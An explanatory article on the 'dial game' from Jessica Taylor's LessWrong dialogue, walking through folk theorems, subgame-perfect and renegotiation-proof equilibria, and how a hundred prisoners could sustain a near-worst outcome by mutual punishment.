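# "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems": a repeated game in which everyone enforces suffering

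## What is the thought experiment, and what is a folk theorem?

The dial game is a thought experiment in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice can depend on what the others choose. It comes from *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, a short fictional dialogue that Jessica Taylor (username jessicata) posted on 1 May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In the game, the players keep themselves in an outcome that is nearly the worst possible for every one of them, although none of them wants it and no outsider imposes it. Such outcomes are consistent with a well-known family of results called the folk theorems.

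A hundred prisoners sit in cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. In each ten-second round, they all feel the same temperature, which is the average of the hundred dials in degrees Celsius. Their bodies repair themselves, so they cannot escape by dying. Each prisoner's utility for a round, a number that measures how good the round is for them, is minus the average temperature. Everyone chooses 99, even though the place would be pleasantly warm if everyone chose 30.

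They do this because all of them follow a rule about a target temperature, the number that everyone is supposed to choose in the current round:

- The target in the first round is 99.
- If anyone sets a dial below the target, the target for the next round is 100.
- If nobody does, the target for the next round is 99.

The rule applies in punishment rounds too, so a prisoner who sets the dial to 99 when the target is 100 causes another round with a target of 100. Setting the dial above the target isn't punished. No guard announces the target, so each prisoner works it out from the earlier rounds. No device enforces it either, and it matters only because the other 99 prisoners act on it.

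(jessicata's first version of the rule kept a running "debt". Every violation added one round at 100 to a queue. With a long queue the extra punishment might come so late that impatient players would hardly care about it, and jessicata rewrote the rule to deal with them.)

### One round and many rounds

Game theorists call a single round, taken by itself, the stage game. In the dial game, the room's temperature is the average of 100 dials, so turning one from 99 down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees. The temperature falls from 99.99 to 99.3 degrees if the others are all at 100, and from 30.69 to 30 if they are all at 30. Setting the dial to 30 is therefore each prisoner's best choice in the stage game, whatever the others do. It is also best for the other prisoners, because this is a common-payoff game, meaning that every outcome gives all players the same payoff.

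A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The stage game has exactly one, with every dial at 30. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a follow-up post by another LessWrong user, stresses that this definition doesn't cover two or more players changing strategy together.

Repetition matters because it allows much richer strategies. In a single round, a strategy is just a number on the dial, but in a repeated game it is a complete plan, with an action for every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. Magazinnik's *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the example of two countries that choose twice between free trade and protection. Each country already has eight strategies, because a plan needs an opening choice, a reply if the other country traded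 freely and a reply if it protected.

Strategies in the endlessly repeated dial game include "always choose 30", "always choose 99" and "choose the target". The room stays at 99 degrees forever if all the prisoners play "always choose 99", and also if they all play "choose the target". But everyone playing "always choose 99" is not an equilibrium, because a prisoner who turned down to 30 would get 0.69 degrees of relief in every round and nobody would respond. When everyone plays "choose the target", the same move leads to a round at 100, which hurts the prisoner more than the move helped. The threat of that round keeps the room at 99, even though the round never takes place as long as everyone complies.

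Players weigh later rounds by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each round counts relative to the one before it. With δ = 0.9, a degree of heat next round counts as much as 0.9 of a degree now, and a degree in the round after that counts as much as 0.81. A payoff of v in every round forever is worth v/(1 − δ) in total. A low δ can represent impatience or a real chance that the game will stop. jessicata's dialogue introduces the theorems with infinitely patient players, who care only about their long-run average payoff.

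A repeated game can produce only feasible payoffs, meaning those that some mixture of stage-game outcomes yields. In the dial game, all players receive the same payoff, and any value from −100 to −30 is feasible. For instance, alternating between a round at 30 and a round at 100 gives an average of −65.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. The worst that 99 prisoners can do to the hundredth is to set their dials to 100. The hundredth prisoner's best reply is 30, which makes the average (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3 and the minmax payoff −99.3. No equilibrium can give a prisoner a lower average payoff than that, since anyone can guarantee at least −99.3 by choosing 30 every round.

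### The theorem

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states a version of the basic folk theorem that applies to any feasible list of payoffs giving every player more than their own minmax payoff. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs.

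The proof is short. Pick actions that yield the desired payoffs and have everyone follow them. If one player departs, all the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever after. (If several players depart at once, the others ignore it, which is legitimate because a Nash equilibrium only has to survive changes by one player.) Now write v for the player's payoff on the agreed path, b for the best payoff available in the round of departure, and m for the minmax payoff. Staying is worth v/(1 − δ). Leaving is worth at most b + δm/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

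δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

Since v is larger than m, the right-hand side is below 1. Sufficiently patient players will therefore stay, because for them a permanent loss outweighs a single round's gain.

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize, gives these payoffs, with the row player's first:

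| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both players defect and get 1 each, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. If the game is repeated forever, it also has an equilibrium in which both always cooperate, each planning to defect forever if the other ever defects. Here v is 2, b is 3 and m is 1, so cooperation can be sustained when δ is at least 1/2. Magazinnik's free-trade game has the same structure, with payoffs of 10 for mutual free trade, 12 for protecting alone and 4 for a trade war, so the threshold is 1/4. Both examples require that there be no known last round. If the players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

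Aumann's prize lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), gives another example in which punishment also hurts the punisher, as it does in the dial game. Rowena chooses between an even split, which gives each player 10, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to accept the split or cancel it, which leaves both with nothing. If they play only once, Rowena chooses the greedy split and Colin accepts it. In the repeated game, Colin can plan to cancel every split forever once Rowena has been greedy, and the even split becomes an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.9. Aumann says the threat of punishment maintains the equilibrium.

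Aumann sums up the folk theorem with the slogan that repetition enables cooperation, but he counts as cooperative any possible outcome of the game, so long as no player can guarantee something better alone. Setting all hundred dials to 99 meets that definition, because the best temperature any prisoner can guarantee alone is 99.3. So does setting them all to any other temperature from 30 to 99.3. The same argument that allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore also allows the hell. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, draws a related distinction between making good outcomes possible in equilibrium, which repetition does, and ensuring that players get them.

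The "folk" in "folk theorem" refers to folklore. In the 1950s several game theorists believed that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough, and Luce and Raiffa discussed the idea in their 1957 textbook, but nobody could claim the result as their own. According to Sorin, Aumann published the first formal definition of the repeated game in 1959, along with a more general theorem about groups of players who change strategy together. The folk theorem is the special case in which the group has one member. Roger Myerson has recommended the more descriptive name "general feasibility theorem".

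In 1971 James Friedman proved a partial version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. It covers outcomes that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the one-round game. It does not cover the hell, because the dial game's only one-round equilibrium is 30 degrees, and no outcome is better than that. The hell's payoff lies between the one-round equilibrium payoff and the minmax payoff, a range that only more permissive versions of the theorem cover.

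### The dialogue

jessicata's two characters, Rowan and Neal, get to the prisoners by way of an argument about AI. Rowan proposes that if humanity succeeds in building aligned AGI (artificial intelligence with general abilities and goals that fit human values), it should punish people whose "cosmic crimes" had reduced the chance of a good outcome. Neal objects that punishing means deliberately making things worse for another agent, and that agents who do this even in restricted cases can end up in a pretty bad equilibrium.

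Rowan answers with tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Neal replies that tit-for-tat only withholds kindness, since a self-interested player would defect in a single round anyway. Rowan counters that tit-for-tat works even when defecting lowers the player's own payoff. Neal then explains the folk theorems, and Rowan suggests giving players a separate punishment option that lowers the punisher's payoff and lowers the victim's by more.

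Neal answers that mutual cooperation is already a possible equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma without a punishment option. Rowan notices that adding one doesn't raise the best payoffs possible in equilibrium, but lowers everyone's minmax payoff and so allows more bad equilibria. If each player in the table above also had a button that left the other with −5 for the round, whatever the other did, the minmax payoff would drop from 1 to −5, and an equilibrium in which both players average −4 would become possible. Cooperation, which gives each player 2, was already possible without the button. Neal concludes that punishment is useless, but this depends on the assumption that players are infinitely patient.

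Neal uses the prisoners to illustrate how far this can go. He switches on a television showing what is supposedly a simulation built with generative AI and reinforcement learning, and assures Rowan that experts agree none of the AIs in it are conscious. (The simulation is part of the fiction, not something jessicata ran.) Rowan thinks the scene is absurd, since any prisoner could cool the place by turning down a dial. So Neal forces one dial to 30, and the prisoner struggles to turn it back. Six seconds later the dial comes free and everyone, including that prisoner, goes to 100. After another ten seconds they all return to 99. Rowan complains that this only shifts the question to why everyone goes to 100, and Neal answers with the rule about the target.

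Rowan also objects that if you have just seen someone break the pattern, you should expect that they might break it again. Neal agrees and calls this a limitation of Nash equilibrium as a tool for analysis, because the definition holds the other players' strategies fixed and doesn't let anyone learn that someone is playing differently. Neal suggests that combining equilibrium with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting any computable pattern from past data, might let agents learn how the others really behave, but admits that nobody has worked out the solution. Neal considers such a needlessly horrible outcome evidence that something is wrong with current equilibrium notions. Rowan still leaves persuaded that punishment is futile.

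LessWrong's moderators curated the post, promoting it to a wider readership, and many of those readers were baffled. Some took the 99 degrees as a prediction about real prisoners, and some thought the mathematics was wrong. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* was written because its author also found the original unclear; it starts from the prisoner's dilemma and builds up to the dials. A later post, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, opens by calling the hell "not robust". When LessWrong users reviewed the original post, one of them liked it but declined to vote for it because, in their view, it should have made clear that the players start in a contrived, though logically possible, equilibrium. Without that premise the rule about the target seems arbitrary, and readers kept asking why anyone would punish a person who cools the room.

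## Why does no prisoner turn the dial down?

A prisoner who turns the dial down gets a slightly cooler room for ten seconds and a hotter one for the next ten, and the second effect is larger. The same is true of a prisoner who refuses to join in a punishment.

A commenter on jessicata's post suggested imagining that you are the only human in the cages and that the other 99 prisoners are robots that always choose the target. You can't change their program, so you only have to work out which settings of your own dial leave you coolest.

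| Target this round | Your dial | This round | Next round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 99 | 30 | 98.31 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | 30 | 99.3 | 100 |

(The last column assumes that you choose the target again in the next round.)

When the target is 99, turning your dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees now and heats it by a full degree in the next round. You weigh that later degree by your discount factor δ, so you don't benefit if δ is at least 0.69. A smaller cut is worse for you, because turning down to 98, for example, cools the room by only 0.01 degrees and the next round still rises to 100. Turning the dial above the target only heats the room.

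When the target is 100, choosing 30 makes the current round 0.70 degrees cooler but the next round one degree hotter, because the target stays at 100 instead of returning to 99. Joining the punishment is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 0.70.

Some readers couldn't see why anyone would punish a benefactor. A prisoner goes to 100 because the other 99 will treat a low dial as a new violation, not to get revenge for the cool round, which can't be undone. The reasoning is circular, since each prisoner's only reason to choose 100 is what the others will do, but it is consistent.

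The prisoners don't need much patience either. At δ = 0.7 per ten-second round, a degree of heat one minute from now counts about 12% as much as a degree now. Most people care about the next minute much more than that.

### Why it is enough to check one deviation at a time

A prisoner could try a more elaborate plan, such as rebelling for five rounds, complying for two and then rebelling again. There are infinitely many such plans, and the table covers only plans with a single departure from the rule.

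Game theorists deal with this using the single-deviation principle, which *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) states for games in which the distant future matters little. If no player can gain, after any possible history, by changing one action and then returning to their strategy, the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means that they are a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. The test is stricter than Nash equilibrium alone because, if someone did break the rule, carrying out the threatened punishment would have to be in the punishers' own interest.

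The proof starts by supposing that a complicated plan beats the rule. Temperatures differ by at most 70 degrees and later rounds count for less and less, so rounds far enough ahead can't account for the whole gain. (With δ = 0.9, everything after the first hundred rounds is worth less than 0.02 of a degree now.) A plan that follows the complicated one for some finite number of rounds and then returns to the rule must therefore also beat the rule. The last departure in this shorter plan is a single deviation, which by assumption gains nothing, so the plan does at least as well without it. The same argument removes the departure before that, and so on until only the rule is left. Since no removal makes the plan worse, the rule would have to beat itself, which is impossible, so no plan beats the rule.

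After any history in the dial game, the target is either 99 or 100, and the table covers both cases. So jessicata's rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.70.

The check at 100 matters even for someone who only wants to know whether to rebel at 99. Consider a prisoner who sets the dial to 30 and leaves it there forever, a plan that one commenter proposed. If nobody joins in, this prisoner gets 98.31 once and 99.3 in every later round. That is a gain of 0.69 followed by an endless series of losses of 0.3, and it fails to pay when

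0.69 ≤ 0.3δ/(1 − δ),

or when δ is at least about 0.697. At δ = 0.695, then, a single round of rebellion loses slightly and permanent rebellion gains slightly. Anyone who had checked only the first deviation, at target 99, would have missed this. The check at target 100 catches it, because 0.695 is below 0.70.

The principle requires discounting. A lecture handout from a London School of Economics game theory course gives a one-person counterexample. In each of infinitely many rounds the player picks *a* or *b*, and the payoff is 1 if they pick *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always picking *b* yields 0, and changing any single round doesn't help, even though always picking *a* would yield 1. The infinitely patient players in jessicata's dialogue are a similar case, since one round never changes a long-run average, so it is easier to compare whole patterns of play. Complying averages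 99 degrees, which is cooler than the 99.155 average from rebelling every time the target is 99 or the long-run average of 99.3 from always rebelling.

### How hot a room can the rule sustain?

Nothing in the calculation depends on the number 99. Let the normal target be T, and keep the single round at 100 as the punishment. The punishment now costs 100 − T degrees. The harder of the two conditions is still the one for joining the punishment, where the temptation is 0.70 degrees, so the rule works if

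0.7 ≤ δ(100 − T), or equivalently T ≤ 100 − 0.7/δ.

The hottest sustainable target is 99 degrees at δ = 0.7 and about 99.22 at δ = 0.9. The target approaches 99.3 as δ approaches 1, which is the temperature any prisoner can guarantee alone.

Lower targets are easier to sustain because the threatened round at 100 is then a bigger change for the worse:

| Normal target | Smallest δ that sustains it |
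| --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.01 |
| 90 | 0.07 |
| 98 | 0.35 |
| 99 | 0.70 |
| 99.2 | 0.875 |

So every temperature from 30 up to the limit is a subgame-perfect equilibrium under some version of the same rule. A target of 30 needs no threat, since everyone wants to choose 30 anyway. jessicata's choice of 99 makes the example about as extreme as it can be without requiring the prisoners to be very patient.

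### Three versions of the punishment

Much of the argument under the two LessWrong posts came from people having different rules in mind. All three rules below keep the room at 99 and are Nash equilibria for sufficiently patient players, but only one passes the stricter test when players discount the future.

Under the original "debt" rule, each violation adds a round at 100 to a queue, and the debt is the queue's length. A lone rebel can never push the debt above one, so for a single deviator this rule is the same as the final one. But several prisoners might break the rule in the same round, and a strategy has to cover that case too. Suppose they have left a debt of D. Another violation now gains 0.70 degrees and adds a hot round D rounds away, for a discounted loss of only δ to the power D. With δ = 0.9, that loss is 0.73 for a debt of three and 0.66 for a debt of four, so a prisoner facing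 a debt of four would rather turn the dial down. With more patient prisoners, the same problem appears at a larger debt. At δ = 0.99 it appears at a debt of 36, and all hundred prisoners rebelling at once would create a debt of 100. The debt rule is therefore not subgame-perfect for any δ below 1.

Fudenberg and Maskin analysed the same difficulty in 1986. In one of their two-player examples, a player gains 1 by deviating, and in each round of punishment the punisher gets −2 while the deviator gets 0. The punisher will do this only if refusing would bring a longer punishment, whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with a still longer one, and so on. Each level needs a discount factor δ closer to 1, so no fixed δ supports them all.

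In Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy for two players, both players respond to a deviation by holding each other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then return to normal play. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it starts again. Earlier violations don't make the punishment longer, so a new deviation is punished equally soon after any history. The rule that jessicata settled on has this structure, with a hundred players and a punishment one round long.

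*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* uses a simpler rule, in which everyone chooses 99 until somebody deviates and then chooses 100 forever. A deviator's best plan is to stay at 30, which makes the room 98.31 degrees for one round and 99.3 from then on, so this rule is also a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.697. It isn't subgame-perfect for any δ, because once everyone is choosing 100 forever, each prisoner can lower the temperature by 0.70 degrees in every round by turning down to 30, and the others can't punish them any more severely.

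A reader of the follow-up objected that a better plan would be to choose 99 and, if anyone deviates, choose 30 forever. Another reader replied that a prisoner gains nothing by switching to this plan while the other 99 keep to theirs, because nobody deviates and so both plans lead to the same actions. This is why a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out.

### The dispute over subgame perfection

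A critic commenting on jessicata's post wrote that the hell was a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, and later added that it had no way of punishing people who fail to punish. Another reader pointed out that the post's rule does punish them, because a prisoner who chooses 99 when the target is 100 causes another round at 100. The critic replied that they had thought everyone stayed at 100 forever, in which case the objection would have been correct, and withdrew it as far as the mathematics went.

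The retraction does not affect another point in the critic's original comment, that a strategy can fail the test of subgame perfection and still be sensible to have. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing an unfair offer costs the responder money, but someone known to refuse unfair offers may never receive one.

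A commenter on the follow-up correctly pointed out that the sustainable range stops at 99.3 degrees, not at 100 as the post had said. They then argued that no rule for punishing non-punishers could make the hell subgame-perfect, because punishment is effective only up to 99.3 degrees.

The one-round rule stays within this limit. At the start of a punishment, a prisoner who joins in faces one round at 100 and then 99 forever. With discounting, that is equivalent to a constant temperature of 99 + (1 − δ). A prisoner who instead keeps the dial at 30 gets a constant 99.3. Joining in is at least as good when 1 − δ is at most 0.3, which is again the condition δ ≥ 0.70. The punishment is worth joining because the temperature then returns to 99, which it would never do under "100 forever".

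### Why the standard theorem doesn't cover the dial game

The folk theorem described earlier guarantees only Nash equilibria. There is a version for subgame-perfect equilibria in Fudenberg and Maskin, but the dial game fails that version's main condition.

For three or more players, their theorem requires "full dimensionality". The set of feasible payoffs above the minmax must have as many dimensions as there are players, so that each player's payoff can vary independently of the others'. The proof uses this to reward punishers. After they have held a deviator to the minmax payoff for long enough, play moves to an outcome that is slightly better for them than the one they would face if they had been the last to deviate. In the dial game, all hundred players always feel the same temperature, so the set has only one dimension and any reward for the punishers goes equally to the deviator.

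The theorem can fail without this condition. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players, each of whom picks one of two options. All three get 1 if their picks match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are, as long as they discount at all.

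The three players can't all be at their minmax at the same time. If each makes a definite pick, two of the picks must agree, and the third player can join them and get 1. Even if they randomise, at least two players must each choose the same option with probability 1/2 or more, and the third can match them at least a quarter of the time by choosing it too. Now let *a* be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the first round of that equilibrium, some player could deviate and get at least 1/4. Whatever follows is also an equilibrium, so it is worth at least *a*. To deter this deviation, *a* must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, which simplifies to *a* ≥ 1/4.

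No similar gap rules out the hell in the prisoners' game, although it is also a common-payoff game, because everyone choosing 100 holds all the prisoners to their minmax at once. From there, no prisoner alone can get the room below 99.3 degrees. Applied to the dial game, the same argument therefore shows only that no equilibrium can average more than 99.3, which was already clear.

In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) replaced full dimensionality with a weaker condition called non-equivalent utilities. It requires that no two players' payoffs can be made identical by changing the zero point and unit of one player's scale. This lets players threaten a reluctant punisher without making the same threat to the original deviator. The dial game fails the condition for all 4,950 pairs of prisoners, since they all have identical payoffs. But Abreu and colleagues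 also remark that symmetric games need no condition on payoffs if all players can be held to their minmax together. For these games, which include the dial game, the folk theorem essentially follows from Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player argument.

*The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Wen, 1994) gives the general result. It replaces the minmax payoff with an "effective minmax", which accounts for the possibility that someone else with the same interests may rescue a player. For each combination of actions, there is a highest payoff the player could get if either that player or one other player with equivalent payoffs changed their action. The effective minmax is the lowest of these payoffs. In Abreu and colleagues' summary of the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a feasible payoff in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it exceeds the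 effective minmax.

Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, has a small example in which the two values differ. Two players always receive the same payoff, which depends on the row chosen by the first and the column chosen by the second:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 3 | 1 |
| Down | 2 | 0 |

By choosing right, the second player can hold the first to 1, so the first player's ordinary minmax is 1. But the second player can guarantee 2 by choosing left, which also gives the first player 2, so the effective minmax is 2. In the three-player matching game, the effective minmax is 1/4, the same lower bound on payoffs that Fudenberg and Maskin found. In the dial game, another prisoner can help a punished prisoner no more than the punished prisoner can, because each can only turn one dial from 100 to 30. The effective minmax is therefore −99.3,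 the same as the ordinary one, and the payoff of −99 in the hell equilibrium is slightly higher.

All of this assumes that the prisoners set their dials simultaneously. Yoon also shows that in a common-payoff game where only one player can move in each round, the effective minmax rises to the best payoff in the game. A prisoner who turns a dial down leaves it down until their next turn, and the others can turn theirs down in the meantime. If the prisoners had to take turns and were patient enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium would have an average temperature of 30 degrees.

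## Would players ever reach this equilibrium, or stay in it?

The calculations so far show only that no prisoner gains by breaking the rule alone. They don't show how a hundred people would come to follow it, or whether they would keep following it if they could rebel in pairs, talk, make mistakes or learn. Players starting from scratch have no obvious way to reach 99, and players already there could stay only if they were very sure that the others would keep following the rule.

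### Getting there

Suppose you put a hundred newcomers in the cages and explain nothing. Each can see that a lower dial means a cooler room, and nobody has reason to expect a penalty. The target rule deters players from lowering their dials only if nearly everyone already follows it, so the newcomers are unlikely to discover it by trial and error. The folk theorem doesn't predict which temperature they will reach, because every temperature from 30 to just under 99.3 is an equilibrium for patient enough players. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection.

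A commenter under *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* suggested two histories that could lead to 99, both of which rely on something outside the dial game. A sadistic ruler might have imposed the rule. Or the place might once have been freezing, so that high settings helped everyone and punishing low ones made sense, and the rule then remained after it stopped being useful.

Another commenter there simulated the game with simple learning agents. Each agent followed one of four strategies: always 30, always 100, the target rule, or a random number from 30 to 100. At each step, an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise chose again, favouring strategies that had earned better rewards. In all ten runs, every agent was at 30 within 10,000 steps.

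But the agents started with randomly chosen strategies, so at least one dial is almost certainly below the target. The next target is then 100 whatever any one agent does, so the threat deters nobody. The simulation is therefore evidence about whether agents would reach 99, but not about whether they would stay there. A reader asked how long the agents would take to escape if they all started in the bad equilibrium. The commenter explained which line of the script to change, but nobody reported a result.

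### Rebelling together

If k prisoners keep their dials at 30 and everyone else switches to 100, the temperature is 100 − 0.7k. A lone rebel ends up at 99.3 degrees, which is worse than the equilibrium's 99. Two rebels get 97.62 in the first round and 98.6 from then on, so they are better off in every round, regardless of how patient they are.

Cooler hells take more rebels to beat:

| Normal target | Permanent rebels needed to do better | Extra heat for a lone rebel |
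| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 98 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 15 | 9.3 |
| 80 | 29 | 19.3 |
| 50 | 72 | 49.3 |

A stricter concept, strong Nash equilibrium, requires that no group of players can change strategy together and all do better. Everyone choosing 30 passes, since no outcome is better. Everyone choosing 99, or any other temperature above 30, fails because all hundred prisoners could switch to 30 together and be better off. A commenter on jessicata's post pointed this out, but also asked whether adopting the stricter concept was reasonable reassurance or just "wishful concept selection". Two prisoners who would gain by rebelling together might still not do it.

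Consider two prisoners who each choose between following the rule and rebelling permanently, while the other 98 follow the rule. These are the long-run temperatures:

| | The other follows | The other rebels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You follow | 99 | 99.3 |
| You rebel | 99.3 | 98.6 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which a joint venture is best for everyone but joining it alone is worse than staying out. Rebelling leaves a prisoner 0.3 degrees hotter if the other follows the rule and 0.7 degrees cooler if the other rebels too. A patient prisoner should therefore rebel if they think the other is more than 30% likely to do so.

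The hell's stability depends on the chance that at least one of the other 99 prisoners is a permanent rebel. If they decide independently, that chance exceeds 30% once each has a 0.36% chance of being one. So the hell is stable only if each prisoner is almost certain that each of the others will obey.

This is why so many readers thought that a stubborn rebel would start an avalanche. The commenter who proposed staying at 30 forever expected somebody eventually to notice and join in. If the whole room gives in after n rounds, the rebel has endured an extra 0.3 degrees per round in exchange for a room that is 69 degrees cooler from then on. At δ = 0.99, that is worth doing if the others give in within about 540 rounds, or an hour and a half. In the equilibrium they never give in, so the rebel's plan is a mistake unless the other 99 can learn to abandon the rule.

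Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, rank equilibria by critical mass, the smallest number m such that whenever at least m players play their part in the equilibrium, doing so is everyone's best response. In one of their examples, 100,000 citizens choose whether to rebel, and the government jails one rebel at random. A lone rebel is sure to go to jail, but if two or more rebel, each gains on average. Total rebellion therefore has a critical mass of 2. Total obedience has a critical mass of 100,000, because a single rebel would make everyone else want to rebel. Kalai and Kalai call an equilibrium like this fragile.

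The dial game looks the same if prisoners can choose only between the target rule and a permanent 30, with a critical mass of 100 for obedience and 2 for rebellion. But if outsiders may follow any plan, one prisoner could keep choosing 100 unless a particular neighbour chose 31. A reasonably patient neighbour would then prefer 31 to 30, so even "always choose 30" is fragile by that standard.

### A cooler and sturdier hell

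A single committed rebel does so much damage because the original rule has only one level of punishment. Once one prisoner always chooses 30, the target stays at 100. It can't go any higher, so every other prisoner may as well turn their dials down too. Lowering the normal target to 90 doesn't fix this, although it makes being the first rebel much more painful.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* proposes a graded penalty instead. The normal target is 99 − m, where m is the number of rebels the rule is meant to withstand. If d players depart from the target in one round, the next round's target is 99 − m + d, up to a maximum of 100.

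If m = 10, the normal target is 89. Ten committed rebels raise the target to 99, and the room settles at 92.1 degrees. An eleventh would raise the target to 100 and the room to 92.3 degrees, so a patient prisoner doesn't join them. If eleven do commit, the target can't rise any further, and everyone else gains by joining. With sixteen rebels, the room is cooler than the original 89 degrees.

The post says that the scheme breaks down somewhere around m = 30, without working out the exact limit. Suppose m prisoners are already committed to 30. When the target is 100, one more prisoner who turns down for a round cools the room by 0.70 degrees. In the next round, the 100 − m prisoners who still follow the rule set their dials one degree higher than they otherwise would, which heats the room by (100 − m)/100. Obeying is therefore worthwhile if

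δ ≥ 70/(100 − m).

This gives 0.78 for ten rebels, 0.875 for twenty and exactly 1 for thirty. The post's estimate is right for extremely patient prisoners, but at δ = 0.9 the limit is 22 rebels. Withstanding more rebels would require larger steps in the penalty.

### Agreeing to forget it

Suppose the prisoners can talk. Somebody has turned a dial down, so everyone is about to suffer a round at 100. Any prisoner could propose skipping that round, and all hundred would be better off if they did.

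Farrell and Maskin (1989) developed a test based on this idea in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. A subgame-perfect equilibrium prescribes how play continues after each history. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these continuations is worse for every player than another. If one were, the players could agree to switch to the better one.

The 99-degree equilibrium is not renegotiation-proof, since "100 once, then 99 forever" is worse for everyone than "99 forever". The only renegotiation-proof equilibrium is for everyone always to choose 30 degrees. All prisoners have the same payoff, so they rank any two futures the same way. A renegotiation-proof equilibrium must therefore offer equally good futures after every history. Nothing a prisoner does now can then affect how good the future will be, so each prisoner minimises the current temperature by choosing 30.

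Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does survive renegotiation. After a defection, the players can agree that the defector will cooperate for a while as the victim defects. With the payoffs given earlier, the victim then gets 3 per round instead of 2, so the victim doesn't want to cancel the punishment. Renegotiation rules out punishments that hurt everyone, which include every punishment in the dial game.

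Farrell and Maskin doubted that their concept was appropriate for more than two players, because smaller groups might renegotiate among themselves. That doesn't protect the hell from renegotiation, since anything that helps one group of prisoners helps them all. A better reason to think the hell could last is that the prisoners may be unable to negotiate. They are in separate cages, and the dialogue mentions no way for them to communicate except through their dials. A norm can also forbid people to discuss changing it. The commenter who imagined the freezing room compared the hell to taboos that people are punished even for discussing.

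### Forgetting to enforce it

The equilibrium might also decay without anyone planning a rebellion. While everyone complies, a prisoner who plays "always choose 99" does as well as one who plays "choose the target", because the two strategies differ only after a violation. Prisoners could therefore stop being willing to punish, one after another, without lowering their own payoffs. A commenter on jessicata's post argued that this made the equilibrium much less convincing.

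A lone, permanent rebel comes out ahead if at least 30 of the other 99 prisoners always choose 99 instead of enforcing the rule. If j of them do this, the rebel gets 98.31 degrees in the first round and 99.3 − j/100 afterwards. Once j reaches 30, the later rounds are no hotter than 99.

The same commenter offered a repair in which prisoners occasionally set their dials wrongly by accident. Violations then happen, and prisoners actually have to punish them. A prisoner who always chooses 99 now does serious harm. After the first accident the target rises to 100, so a dial at 99 counts as another violation and the target stays there. The room remains at about 99.99 degrees, whereas it would have returned to 99 if that prisoner had chosen 100 for one round.

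The accidents keep the enforcers in practice, but they have to be rare. A prisoner who expects somebody else to slip below the target expects a target of 100 in the next round anyway, so rebelling brings no extra punishment. For very patient prisoners, the threat works only if the chance that nobody else slips is at least about 70%. With a hundred prisoners, each can slip no more than about once in 280 rounds.

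### Taking turns

The prisoners are stuck partly because they all move at once. Yoon showed that patient prisoners who took turns would end up at 30 degrees. That result builds on *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996), whose version covers games with any finite number of players in which all players receive the same payoff.

Their argument starts with the best outcome already in place. If all the dials are at 30 and it is your turn, staying gives you the best possible temperature now, so you would turn your dial up only if staying led to a worse future. But whoever is supposed to cause that worse future would suffer from it as much as you, so they would do it only to avoid something worse still, and so on. Each threat has to be worse than the last by at least a fixed amount, which can't continue forever because the room can't get hotter than 100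 degrees. So nobody leaves 30. Patient players who start elsewhere will turn their dials down when their turn comes, knowing that the others will follow and nobody will turn theirs back up.

Lagunoff and Matsui note that this argument fails for infinitely patient players, like those in jessicata's dialogue, because the extra losses can become arbitrarily small. Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2014) found a similar result for two players with common interests who can revise their choices at different times before a deadline.

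### What the players believe about each other

Several game theorists have studied a version of Rowan's objection, asking whether a little uncertainty about how the others will behave is enough to get players out of bad equilibria.

*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) studies repeated two-player games with common interests, where one outcome is better for both players than every other. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton that remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, rather than a rational player. The possible automata include every one that repeats a single action forever. Under these conditions, every equilibrium in which players don't randomise gives both of them close to their best payoff.

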